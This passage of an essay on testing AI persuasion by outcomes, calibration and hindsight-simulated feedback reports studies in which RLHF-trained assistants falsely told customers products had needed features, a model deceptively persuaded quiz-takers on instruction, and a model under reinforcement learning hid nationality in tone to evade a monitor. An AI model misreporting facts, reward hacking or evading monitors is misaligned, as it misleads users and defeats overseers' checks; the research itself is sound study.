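The outcome should still change the homeowner's opinion, though it is hard to know by how much. Baron and Hershey gave their participants everything the physician knew, so the result could add nothing. They accept that results are fair evidence when the judge knows much less than the person who made the decision, especially if that person has a motive to deceive. The homeowner is in that position because she could not follow the calculation and does not know how reliable the assistant is.

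An honest adviser might recommend options that succeed 80 percent of the time and say so, while a misleading adviser recommends options that succeed 60 percent of the time and claims 95 percent. If clients regret taking the advice whenever the option fails, 20 percent of the honest adviser's clients will regret it, as will 40 percent of the misleading adviser's.

A single regret therefore doubles the odds that the adviser was the misleading one. A client who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 67 percent sure that she was misled. If only one adviser in ten is misleading, she should be just 18 percent sure, since more than four in five regretful clients would have had an honest adviser. Satisfaction is weaker evidence, and would lower the first client's estimate only from 50 percent to 43. Condemning an adviser whenever a client felt regret would be a mistake in 20 percent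 of the honest adviser's cases and would miss 60 percent of the misleading adviser's.

More cases help, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose an auditor compares the two regret rates and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard approximation for the number of cases needed from each adviser is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.2)^2} \approx 78,$$

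where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 82, so about 80 cases per adviser is a fair summary.

No homeowner will ask about 80 walls, but an AI assistant may give similar advice to thousands of people, and its developer could pool their outcomes in a way that nobody could for a local engineer. The pooled cases would have to be about equally risky, because an adviser who took on crumbling houses would have more clients with regrets than one who saw only new houses.

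Even 80 cases for each adviser would not prove that either had misled clients. A third adviser might recommend the same 60 percent options and openly describe them as such. If that adviser's clients still took the advice, they would regret it just as often as the misleading adviser's clients. Regret rates measure how good the options were, but the misleading adviser's fault was misdescribing them.

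### Comparing stated confidence with results

An adviser is *calibrated* if the things it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Checking calibration means comparing each adviser's record with its own claims, which takes far fewer cases here. If the misleading adviser's options succeeded 95 percent of the time, as it claimed, three or more failures in ten would happen only about 1 percent of the time. At their true success rate, this happens 83 percent of the time. The honest adviser also has three or more failures in about a third of such runs, but that is expected given its stated figure of 80 percent. The same three failures are therefore strong evidence against the misleading adviser and very little evidence against the honest one, as they should be in an outcome test.

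Ten cases are enough only because the lie is so large. Exposing an adviser who claimed a 70 percent success rate but delivered 60 percent would take about 170 cases.

Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For an adviser who always states a probability $p$ and succeeds at a rate $q$, the expected score is

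$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The first term is the penalty for misstating the odds, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the adviser states them correctly.

| Adviser | Claims | Succeeds | Penalty for misstatement | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Misleading | 95% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Frank about weaker options | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

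The penalty column distinguishes the misleading adviser from the frank one, which regret rates could not do. It also allows for bad luck, because an adviser who says that one option in five will fail is not penalized when one in five does.

Calibration also has gaps. An adviser could give accurate odds for every option it recommends while leaving out a better one that pays it no commission. Averages can also hide errors, because an assistant's overconfidence about walls can offset its underconfidence about roofs. Many assistants give no number to check. The homeowner's assistant told her that the wall carried a small fraction of what it could bear, and an auditor would have to guess what probability that implied. The method also drops the question the outcome test started from, since an auditor doesn't need to ask her whether she endorses anything.

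Researchers can also check whether a person's confidence matches the facts after an AI has argued with her. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), help from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time raised people's accuracy on a set of questions from about 56 to 69 percent. But those who saw the model's arguments ended with a worse Brier score than those who did not (0.376 against 0.329), so the arguments seem to have made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

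Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This happened even though they learned the correct answer after every trial.

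### Forecasts that later resolved

Forecasting questions are close to ideal for an outcome test because nobody can look up the answer until after the conversation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, included them with trivia and trick questions in a ten-question quiz that paid participants for correct answers. Participants predicted, for instance, whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day or whether it would rain in Phoenix. The researchers told the persuader, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

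People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Across all question types, truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. Human persuaders raised it by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered it by the same amount when deceptive.

On the forecasts, however, Claude did not know the answer either. The researchers gave it recent trends and told it to treat whatever it thought most likely as correct. When it had to mislead someone, it was supposed to argue for the outcome it thought less likely, but less likely outcomes sometimes happen. Anyone Claude had persuaded to make a forecast that came true this way would have had good reason to thank it, and a tester who looked only at results would have passed a persuader that was trying to deceive.

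Liu and colleagues measured how persuasion affected accuracy, but they did not follow up with participants to see whether it lasted, so we don't know what people would have said about it afterwards. Their analysis of the chats does support checking how confident an adviser sounded. Claude used words like "absolutely" and "definitely" more than the humans did, and this partly accounted for its advantage, though the analysis was exploratory and only counted words. They also cite earlier research in which confident speakers lost their extra credibility once listeners learned the speakers had been wrong. This suggests that people trust an overconfident adviser less, provided they see the result and remember how sure the adviser sounded.

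### Going back to people who took AI advice

The largest follow-up of ordinary advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers reached about 95 percent of participants and asked what they had done and how they felt.

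Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, and the rate was about the same whether the stakes were high or low. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who ignored it. Their well-being had also improved more.

The control group's results cast doubt on this apparent success of the AI's advice. Chatting about hobbies had also produced advice, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed it. Those who did were happier with it by the same one point. Straight after the conversation, average well-being was slightly lower among the people with problems than in the control group, but by the follow-up the two groups were indistinguishable. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice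 and feel better for other reasons. Reports of following advice may also be unreliable, because people forget what they did or say what they think researchers want to hear.

Judging advice by whether people felt better after taking it requires a comparison with similar people who got different advice. Even then, feeling better shows only that they are glad about the result. Nobody asked these participants whether the model's claims were true or whether they approved of how it had persuaded them.

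Short-term gladness can mislead too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with its users to one that avoided doing so. Users of the relationship-seeking AI felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and their longer-term psychosocial health did not benefit.

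Endorsement can also grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot slightly more useful with each session and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. A tester who saw only the rising ratings could not tell whether the advice was improving or people were getting used to the chatbot.

### Beliefs that no outcome settles

Many of the beliefs that an AI might change are never tested by how things turn out. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of a job application or a business decision depend on so many other things that a failure may be only weak evidence that the advice was bad. They add that historical, interpersonal and political questions may never have a decisive result.

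Outcomes often don't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an assistant tells a homeowner that her wall is about to fail, and she pays for new foundations. The wall stands, and she is grateful, but she will never learn whether it would have stood anyway. If the assistant wrongly advises someone to leave a wall alone, the wall may fall and reveal the mistake, but an unnecessary repair usually goes undetected. An assistant judged only by outcomes would therefore do best to recommend expensive repairs to everyone.

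Baron and Hershey make a similar point about medicine, where the result of the treatment not chosen is usually unknown. Knowing that result would not necessarily make people judge the decision more fairly. When they told participants what a rejected gamble would have paid, participants rated the decision to reject it about 5 points lower, on a scale from −30 to 30, if the gamble would have won than if it would have lost.

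A control group can fill part of this gap. If engineers repaired a randomly chosen half of a large set of similar walls and watched the rest, they could learn how often the repair was needed, but they still could not tell an individual owner whether her wall had needed it.

That approach fails for events that happen only once. Fischhoff imagines someone claiming that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. Nobody can prove either figure wrong, because the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100 percent. If an assistant persuaded a reader that the world had barely escaped nuclear war, events could not prove it wrong. Other historical claims have observable consequences. If a king died of arsenic poisoning, for example, a laboratory should find arsenic in his hair, but that test may not happen in the reader's lifetime.

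Moral beliefs are even harder to judge by how things turned out. Suppose an assistant persuades someone that eating meat is wrong. She may later feel healthier, or miss her family's Sunday roast, but neither is evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. If the assistant's argument relied on facts about how farms treat pigs, she could visit a farm and check them. But if she accepts all the facts and still doubts the conclusion, no later outcome will settle the question. Asking her again whether she agrees would be useful only if she had since heard a better argument or heard from someone better informed.

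## Training AI on feedback given after simulated outcomes

An outcome test comes too late for the person who took bad advice, but a developer could use the results to train an assistant that gives better advice to others. Collecting real outcomes would be slow, since it may take years to find out whether leaving a cracked wall alone was wise. It would also mean letting people act on bad advice to collect data. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome instead, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A language model describes what would probably happen if the person acted on the advice, and the rater sees this description before giving a rating.

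### From a conversation to a training signal

For a shopping assistant, one round of RLHS goes like this:

1. **Conversation.** A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and asks the assistant about three sets. The assistant has a table of their features that the customer cannot see.
2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the three or leaves without buying.
3. **Simulated outcome.** A *world model*, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, generates the consequence. The customer might discover that the new set is not 8K after all.
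4. **Rating.** A rater who knows both the conversation and the outcome compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.
5. **Training.** The developer adjusts the assistant towards the answers that raters preferred, as in ordinary RLHF.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. Liang and colleagues also varied how much the rater learns in that step. *Partial hindsight* gives the rater limited information, such as whether the product has the required feature, while *oracle hindsight* gives the rater all the information.

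In the main experiments, a single large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The assistants being trained were two smaller models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. No human rated anything during training, and people tried the assistants only after training was finished.

### Keeping the sales talk out of the simulation

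The argument for RLHS compares two ways of estimating how much good a conversation did. Let $s$ be the state of the world, for instance whether the ground under the homeowner's wall is moving, and let $z^H$ be her state of mind after the conversation. Her preferences are $\theta^H$. $EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)$ is how well things will go for her on average if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on what she now believes. Without the time subscripts, the *foresight value* is

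$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big].$$

This is an average over possible states of the world, in which each state counts according to how likely she thinks it is, $b^H$. The *hindsight value* is

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big].$$

Here each state counts according to how likely the world model thinks it is, $P^W$, given the world model's own information $z^W$.

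Her state of mind appears inside the brackets in both formulas, as it should, because advice does good or harm by changing what people do. In the foresight value, her state of mind also sets the weights, so an assistant can earn a higher rating just by raising her hopes.

Suppose leaving the wall alone is worth 1 to her if the ground is stable, because she saves the engineer's fee, and −10 if the ground is moving. Calling the engineer is worth 0 either way. The confident calculation leaves her 98 percent sure that the ground is stable. Leaving the wall alone then seems to be worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, so she prefers the confident reply to a cautious one that sends her to the engineer. If the world model gives an 80 percent chance of stable ground, leaving the wall alone is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and the cautious reply is better.

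Suppose the developer pastes the whole conversation into the world model's prompt. A language model tends to continue a text consistently with what came before, so after an expert-sounding passage on the strength of old brick, it will probably generate a future in which the wall stands. If its estimate also rises to 98 percent, the hindsight value is 0.78 again, and the assistant can earn a higher rating by sounding sure. Liang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt, which needs to include her decision but not the argument that led to it.

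There is separate evidence that ratings depend on what raters believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can contain errors without undermining the method, because the assistant's words don't affect those errors and so the assistant has no incentive to make them worse. They are right about the incentive, but if the world model doesn't account for clay and rates every such wall 98 percent safe, training will still reward the confident calculation. How accurate the simulation has to be depends on the decision. In this example, the better reply changes only when the chance of stable ground passes 10/11, or about 91 percent, so an estimate of 85 percent would give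 the same training signal as the correct 80 percent.

Simulation also reduces the effect of luck compared with waiting for real outcomes. The homeowner will see only one future for her wall, and luck may decide it. A developer can simulate a hundred futures for the same crack, so the luck mostly averages out.

### How much of the future a rater needs

Raters can read only so much, so the simulated future has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues work out how much this could matter. They assume that the person receives a reward at each step, between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the rater learns what happens for $N$ steps after the conversation, the remaining steps can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

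$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward range of 1, one assistant could be better than another by at most 10 in total.

| Steps the rater learns about ($N$) | Most that the remaining steps could change the comparison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 20 | about 1.1 |
| 50 | about 0.05 |

Ordinary RLHF corresponds to the first row, where nearly all the consequences that matter are still to come. If each step is a year, the rater would need to follow the homeowner's wall for decades to be sure. That is the worst case, and most advice shows its effects sooner. The result also depends heavily on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the greatest possible difference is 100, and 60 of that is still undetermined after 50 steps. Matching the relative precision of the last row would take more than 500 steps.

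The theorem built on this bound concerns a *Boltzmann-rational* rater, who usually prefers the better outcome but makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close. Suppose one outcome is better by 1 in the long run, and the rater is consistent enough to pick it 73 percent of the time after learning the whole future. If the rater sees only 20 steps of that future, the theorem guarantees only that they pick the better outcome between 48 and 89 percent of the time, but with 50 steps the range narrows to between 72 and 74 percent.

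The theorem assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover advice that changes what she wants. It also assumes that the rater makes only random errors in judging outcomes, but outcome bias pushes ratings the same way every time. Developers rarely check how reliable their raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which reported no statistics on how often raters agreed with one another.

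The bound also doesn't cover errors in the simulation. If the world model represents the ground incorrectly, simulating fifty years will be no more useful than simulating one.

### The shopping experiments

The main experiments used a simulated marketplace with ten kinds of product. Each customer had one absolute requirement and chose among three options with eight features each. The assistant's table listed each feature as present, absent or not specified.

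Liang and colleagues scored each conversation for *true utility*. A conversation scored 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution, one at $1,438, which would score 1, and one at $1,860, which would score 0.77. The table gave no resolution for a third at $1,010. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 set was 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

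The table shows average results for Llama-2-7b, with both columns on a scale from −1 to 1. The model was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, in which the model keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
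| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings, but the purchases scored −0.71 on average. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of these customers bought something without the feature they needed. Training on hindsight feedback raised the average to +0.18, a large improvement but still a modest score, since customers who bought nothing would have averaged 0. Even perfect advice would average less than 1, because sometimes none of the three options was suitable.

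The last row matters because a developer will not always have a better model to simulate outcomes. Llama-2-7b simulated them less accurately than the larger model, yet training on its simulations helped almost as much. But outcomes in this marketplace depended on little more than whether a product had a certain feature. In the wall example, an assistant that leaves the ground out of its calculation would probably leave it out of the simulation too.

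Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Immediate feedback did less harm with DPO, giving a utility of −0.51, and partial hindsight again reached +0.18. PPO may do more harm because the model can keep searching for answers that the reward model overrates. The pattern also held when Llama-3-8b recommended restaurants and advised on online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

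The effects carried over, more weakly, to tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 on the tasks that check for made-up information. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the marketplace and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Sycophancy, measured by how much the model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, hardly changed, going from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight.

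Training on immediate feedback might have left the assistant confused about the products or taught it to misreport them. *Machine Bullshit*, by the same group, used the marketplace again to test which had happened. The researchers varied one entry in the assistant's table, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of the cases where it did not and in 20.9 percent of those where the table gave no information. After RLHF, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 percent.

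The researchers also estimated what the model believed, using the probabilities it assigned to each answer on a multiple-choice question about the feature. Those beliefs stayed roughly as accurate as before, but the model's claims to customers largely stopped reflecting them. Better information would therefore not necessarily have made the assistant more honest. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* recommends hindsight simulation as a remedy.

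### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of the two assistants. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about the price, or decide. They rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

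| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. The other three differences were large and statistically significant. Immediate ratings correlated detectably with true utility only for the second assistant. If that result holds elsewhere, hindsight training might also make people's first impressions more informative.

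The hindsight rating tested the outcome only for buyers, because people who did not buy received no further information before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly told someone that none of the televisions was suitable, that person could leave satisfied and remain so.

The sample was also less varied than 200 participants suggests, because the researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance, all for the same ten scenarios. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and no one actually bought a television. A participant whose chosen television lacked 8K resolution could see that the assistant had been wrong but had lost nothing.

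A further check compared human choices with those of the language model that had stood in for human raters during training. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two shops, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model with a true agreement rate of 80 percent would still match all ten about one time in nine. The scenarios also came from the same marketplace, where it is fairly obvious which customer did better.

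### How far a television resembles a wall

The shopper and the homeowner both depend on an assistant for something they cannot check, the shopper because they cannot see the table and the homeowner because they do not know enough to follow the calculation. To that extent, the marketplace is a real case of persuasion that the customer cannot check, and it shows that immediate ratings can teach an assistant to exploit a customer's ignorance.

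The case is unusually easy in other respects. The assistant makes a plain claim about one feature, and the outcome shows whether the claim was true. A disappointed buyer learns both that she has the wrong television and that the assistant misinformed her, so she hardly needs to distinguish her view of the result from her view of the assistant's influence. Luck plays no part either, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't change after she buys it.

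What happens to the wall will not show the homeowner which step in the assistant's argument was wrong. A world model can simulate a future in which the crack widens, but it can't supply the missing step unless it has information about foundations that the assistant left out. In the marketplace, the assistant's table already contained the relevant facts, so the experiments give good evidence that hindsight can discourage an assistant from misreporting information it has. They do not test whether hindsight can discourage a persuasive argument when the assistant does not know whether the argument is sound.

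Omissions can go unnoticed even in a shop. In one conversation from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant, trained with partial hindsight, said that only the $950 model qualified, although its table also listed adjustable racks for a $770 model. The customer bought the $950 model and would have no reason to complain after learning that its racks adjust, so partial hindsight would miss the mistake. Oracle hindsight should catch it, but only if someone knows about the alternative that the assistant left out.

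Both assistants were also small models, several generations behind those in use in 2026. A stronger model might simulate outcomes far better, as Liang and colleagues hope, but it might also mislead people in subtler ways than inventing a feature.

### Approving advice in advance

Rewarding an assistant for results carries its own risk, because the assistant may learn to improve the measurements without improving what they measure. Suppose the homeowner's assistant stays in touch for years and is rewarded when the gauge on the crack in her house shows no movement. It could learn to suggest that she read the gauge every spring, when the clay is wet and the crack is closed. Each message would look harmless, but her later endorsement would rest on readings whose timing the assistant had chosen.

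This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish hacks that need only one step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear, from those in which an early step sets up a later payoff. To prevent the second kind, they propose that an overseer approve each action in advance. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA chooses the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

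$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove. The overseer has to make that judgement without observing what the action leads to. Suggesting spring readings would then earn a reward only if the overseer thought it a good idea at the time.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, which the researchers had constructed, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same income and expenses favourably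 for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised this. Under MONA, the model did not learn to convey nationality this way, and it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing the approval on a simulated outcome. For each rewritten application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision determined the approval. The hidden signals came back, and the researchers present this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback, citing RLHS as the method they mean.

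The criticism does carry over to persuasion. RLHS keeps the conversation from the world model but has to show it to the simulated customer, whose decision the advice is meant to affect. The assistant is therefore rewarded for any wording that gets people to act in ways that lead to highly rated outcomes. That is harmless when honest advice works best. But the man whose assistant invented a boiler recall discovered a real leak because of the lie. If enough boilers leak, training on how glad people are afterwards will reward inventing recalls. A rater could prevent this by marking down the lie, but only after learning that there was no recall, and finding the leak wouldn't show them that.

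Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the overseer's approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The first two use the overseer's own predictions. The fourth and fifth use simulated outcomes, with the overseer acting in the simulation in the fourth and the AI acting in the fifth. The sixth is ordinary reinforcement learning on real outcomes. Hindsight simulation is closest to the fourth, because the person who received the advice also acts on it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that with the fourth method, an AI able to nudge the overseer's choices would have an incentive to do so.

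However, MONA alone does little to solve the homeowner's original problem. The assistant persuaded her with one message, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy. They also acknowledge that it leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. If the homeowner gives the approval, this is foresight feedback again. An engineer would be a much better approver because he would notice that the calculation ignored the ground. Most of the protection would then come from his knowledge, and little from his approving the action in advance.

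Relying on experts also has a drawback, because they can reject a good action if its merit only becomes clear later. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it beforehand. Similarly, a panel of specialists in 1980 would probably not have approved an assistant's recommendation of antibiotics for stomach ulcers, but the patients' recovery would have counted in its favour.

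The better method depends on what could go wrong. When an answer stands alone and a simulation can show its consequences fairly reliably, hindsight corrects errors that an ignorant rater would reward. The case for advance approval is stronger when an assistant advises someone over months and can influence which outcomes she sees. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and intended it mainly for much more capable future ones. For single-step problems, they would rather improve the rater's ability to judge the answer than show the rater an outcome.

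### Other ways to reward later effects

RLHS simulates what happens after a conversation, whereas *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of the conversation and rewards a reply for its effect on it. This can teach an assistant to ask a useful question instead of guessing, and a question about the soil would have helped the homeowner. But the simulation stops when the conversation ends. If she leaves happy with the wrong advice, the method will detect a problem only if whatever scores the conversation can recognise that the advice is wrong.

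Developers could also collect real outcomes, but few do. Liang and colleagues published the final version of their paper in July 2026. That November, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) still described training as mostly dependent on people's reactions in the moment. The paper explains that long-term studies are hard to scale and that changes in someone's life are hard to trace to something a model did. Their findings usually arrive after developers have built the model and rarely influence how they train the next one.

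Denton and colleagues also draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. Companies noticed that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the longer run and began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back, which can reward addictive products. A later measurement is therefore not always a better one. For example, an assistant could score well on return visits by making the homeowner anxious about every crack in her house.

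In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They suggest following up with users days or weeks later and rewarding the model for outcomes such as less regret. They describe several possible training signals, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding option scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. A more demanding option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their actual results, which requires waiting for those results.

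The prediction model would need some care when the person could not check the assistant's persuasion, because it would base its forecast on the conversation, which Liang and colleagues keep out of their simulation. If it had learned from people who mostly never found out that their advice was bad, a confident and well-argued reply would raise its forecast, just as it raised the homeowner's hopes. The developer would have to train it on outcomes that someone had checked, and collect new ones as the assistant's style of argument changed.

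Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased, patchy and intrusive. They propose following up only with users who agree to it, collecting as little as possible, and using the answers first to evaluate assistants and later to train them.

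## Beliefs that survive an expert debrief

In the debrief test, the homeowner is asked again after an engineer explains the facts, so she doesn't have to wait years to see whether the crack widens. But experiments since the 1970s show that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. And when people do give up a belief, they may only be trusting a new adviser as blindly as they trusted the old one.

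### Explaining the facts and explaining the influence

A *debrief about the facts* covers what is true about the subject of the persuasion, as when the engineer tells the homeowner that her house stands on clay. A *debrief about the influence* covers how she was persuaded, for instance that the assistant never considered the ground, or that its developer had instructed it to discourage repairs.

The man with the leaking boiler needs to learn both that the leak is real and that the assistant invented the recall. A technician can confirm the leak without knowing about the invention, and someone who told him only about the invented recall would leave him unsure whether to turn the boiler off.

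### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

*Belief perseverance* is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that its original basis was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) demonstrated it in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then later admitted that they had fixed the results in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher than those told they had failed. Observers who had watched everything, including the debriefing, also kept the false impression.

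Ross and colleagues called this standard explanation "outcome" debriefing because it dealt with the participant's result on the task. They also tried "process" debriefing, in which they discussed how such impressions persist. This generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves. So admitting that the evidence was false worked better when the researchers also explained how people tend to respond to false evidence.

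In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) looked for the reason beliefs survive a debrief. They gave students two case studies, about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Half the students read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the other was cautious, and the rest read the reverse. The researchers then revealed that they had made up both cases and did not know how risk-taking was actually related to success. In the second experiment, before learning this, some of the 60 students wrote an explanation of why risk-taking should help or hurt a firefighter.

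Afterwards, the students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. The table shows how many percentage points more often they expected good firefighters to choose it.

| | Shown that risk-takers succeed | Shown that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debrief | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Debrief only | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Wrote an explanation, then debrief | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

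The debrief closed more than half of the gap when students had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth when they had. Each group had only ten students, so the exact sizes are uncertain, though the effect of writing an explanation was statistically significant. Anderson, Lepper and Ross suggest that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. Once a student has pictured a brave firefighter saving a family while a timid one stands by, the picture remains plausible whether or not the case studies were real. One student warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite relationship.

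The same could happen to the homeowner. After the assistant told her that the crack came from old settlement, she may have remembered that the house is a century old and that her neighbour has a similar crack. If the engineer shows her that the calculation was worthless, she will still have those thoughts.

Keeping the belief is sometimes reasonable. Anderson, Lepper and Ross point out that bad evidence can remind someone of good evidence, or draw her attention to a real cause. But their two groups kept opposite beliefs, so at least one group must have been wrong. A tester who sees only that the homeowner still believes her wall is safe cannot tell whether she has independent reasons or just a story she kept after the calculation was discredited.

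### Corrected claims that people still use

Psychologists have found a related effect, which they call *continued influence*, in corrected news and factual claims. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes the classic design. Participants read that flammable material may have caused a warehouse fire, and some then read that the place where it was supposedly stored had been empty. All of them later answer questions about the fire, and researchers check whether those who read the correction still use the flammable material to explain the cause. Other studies compare corrected readers with people who never saw the false claim. According to *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, the corrected readers typically remain somewhat influenced by it.

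Reviews differ widely on the size of the effect. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples by Chan and colleagues, put the influence remaining after correction at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. This influence was stronger when people had produced their own reasons for the false claim, much as with the firefighters. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

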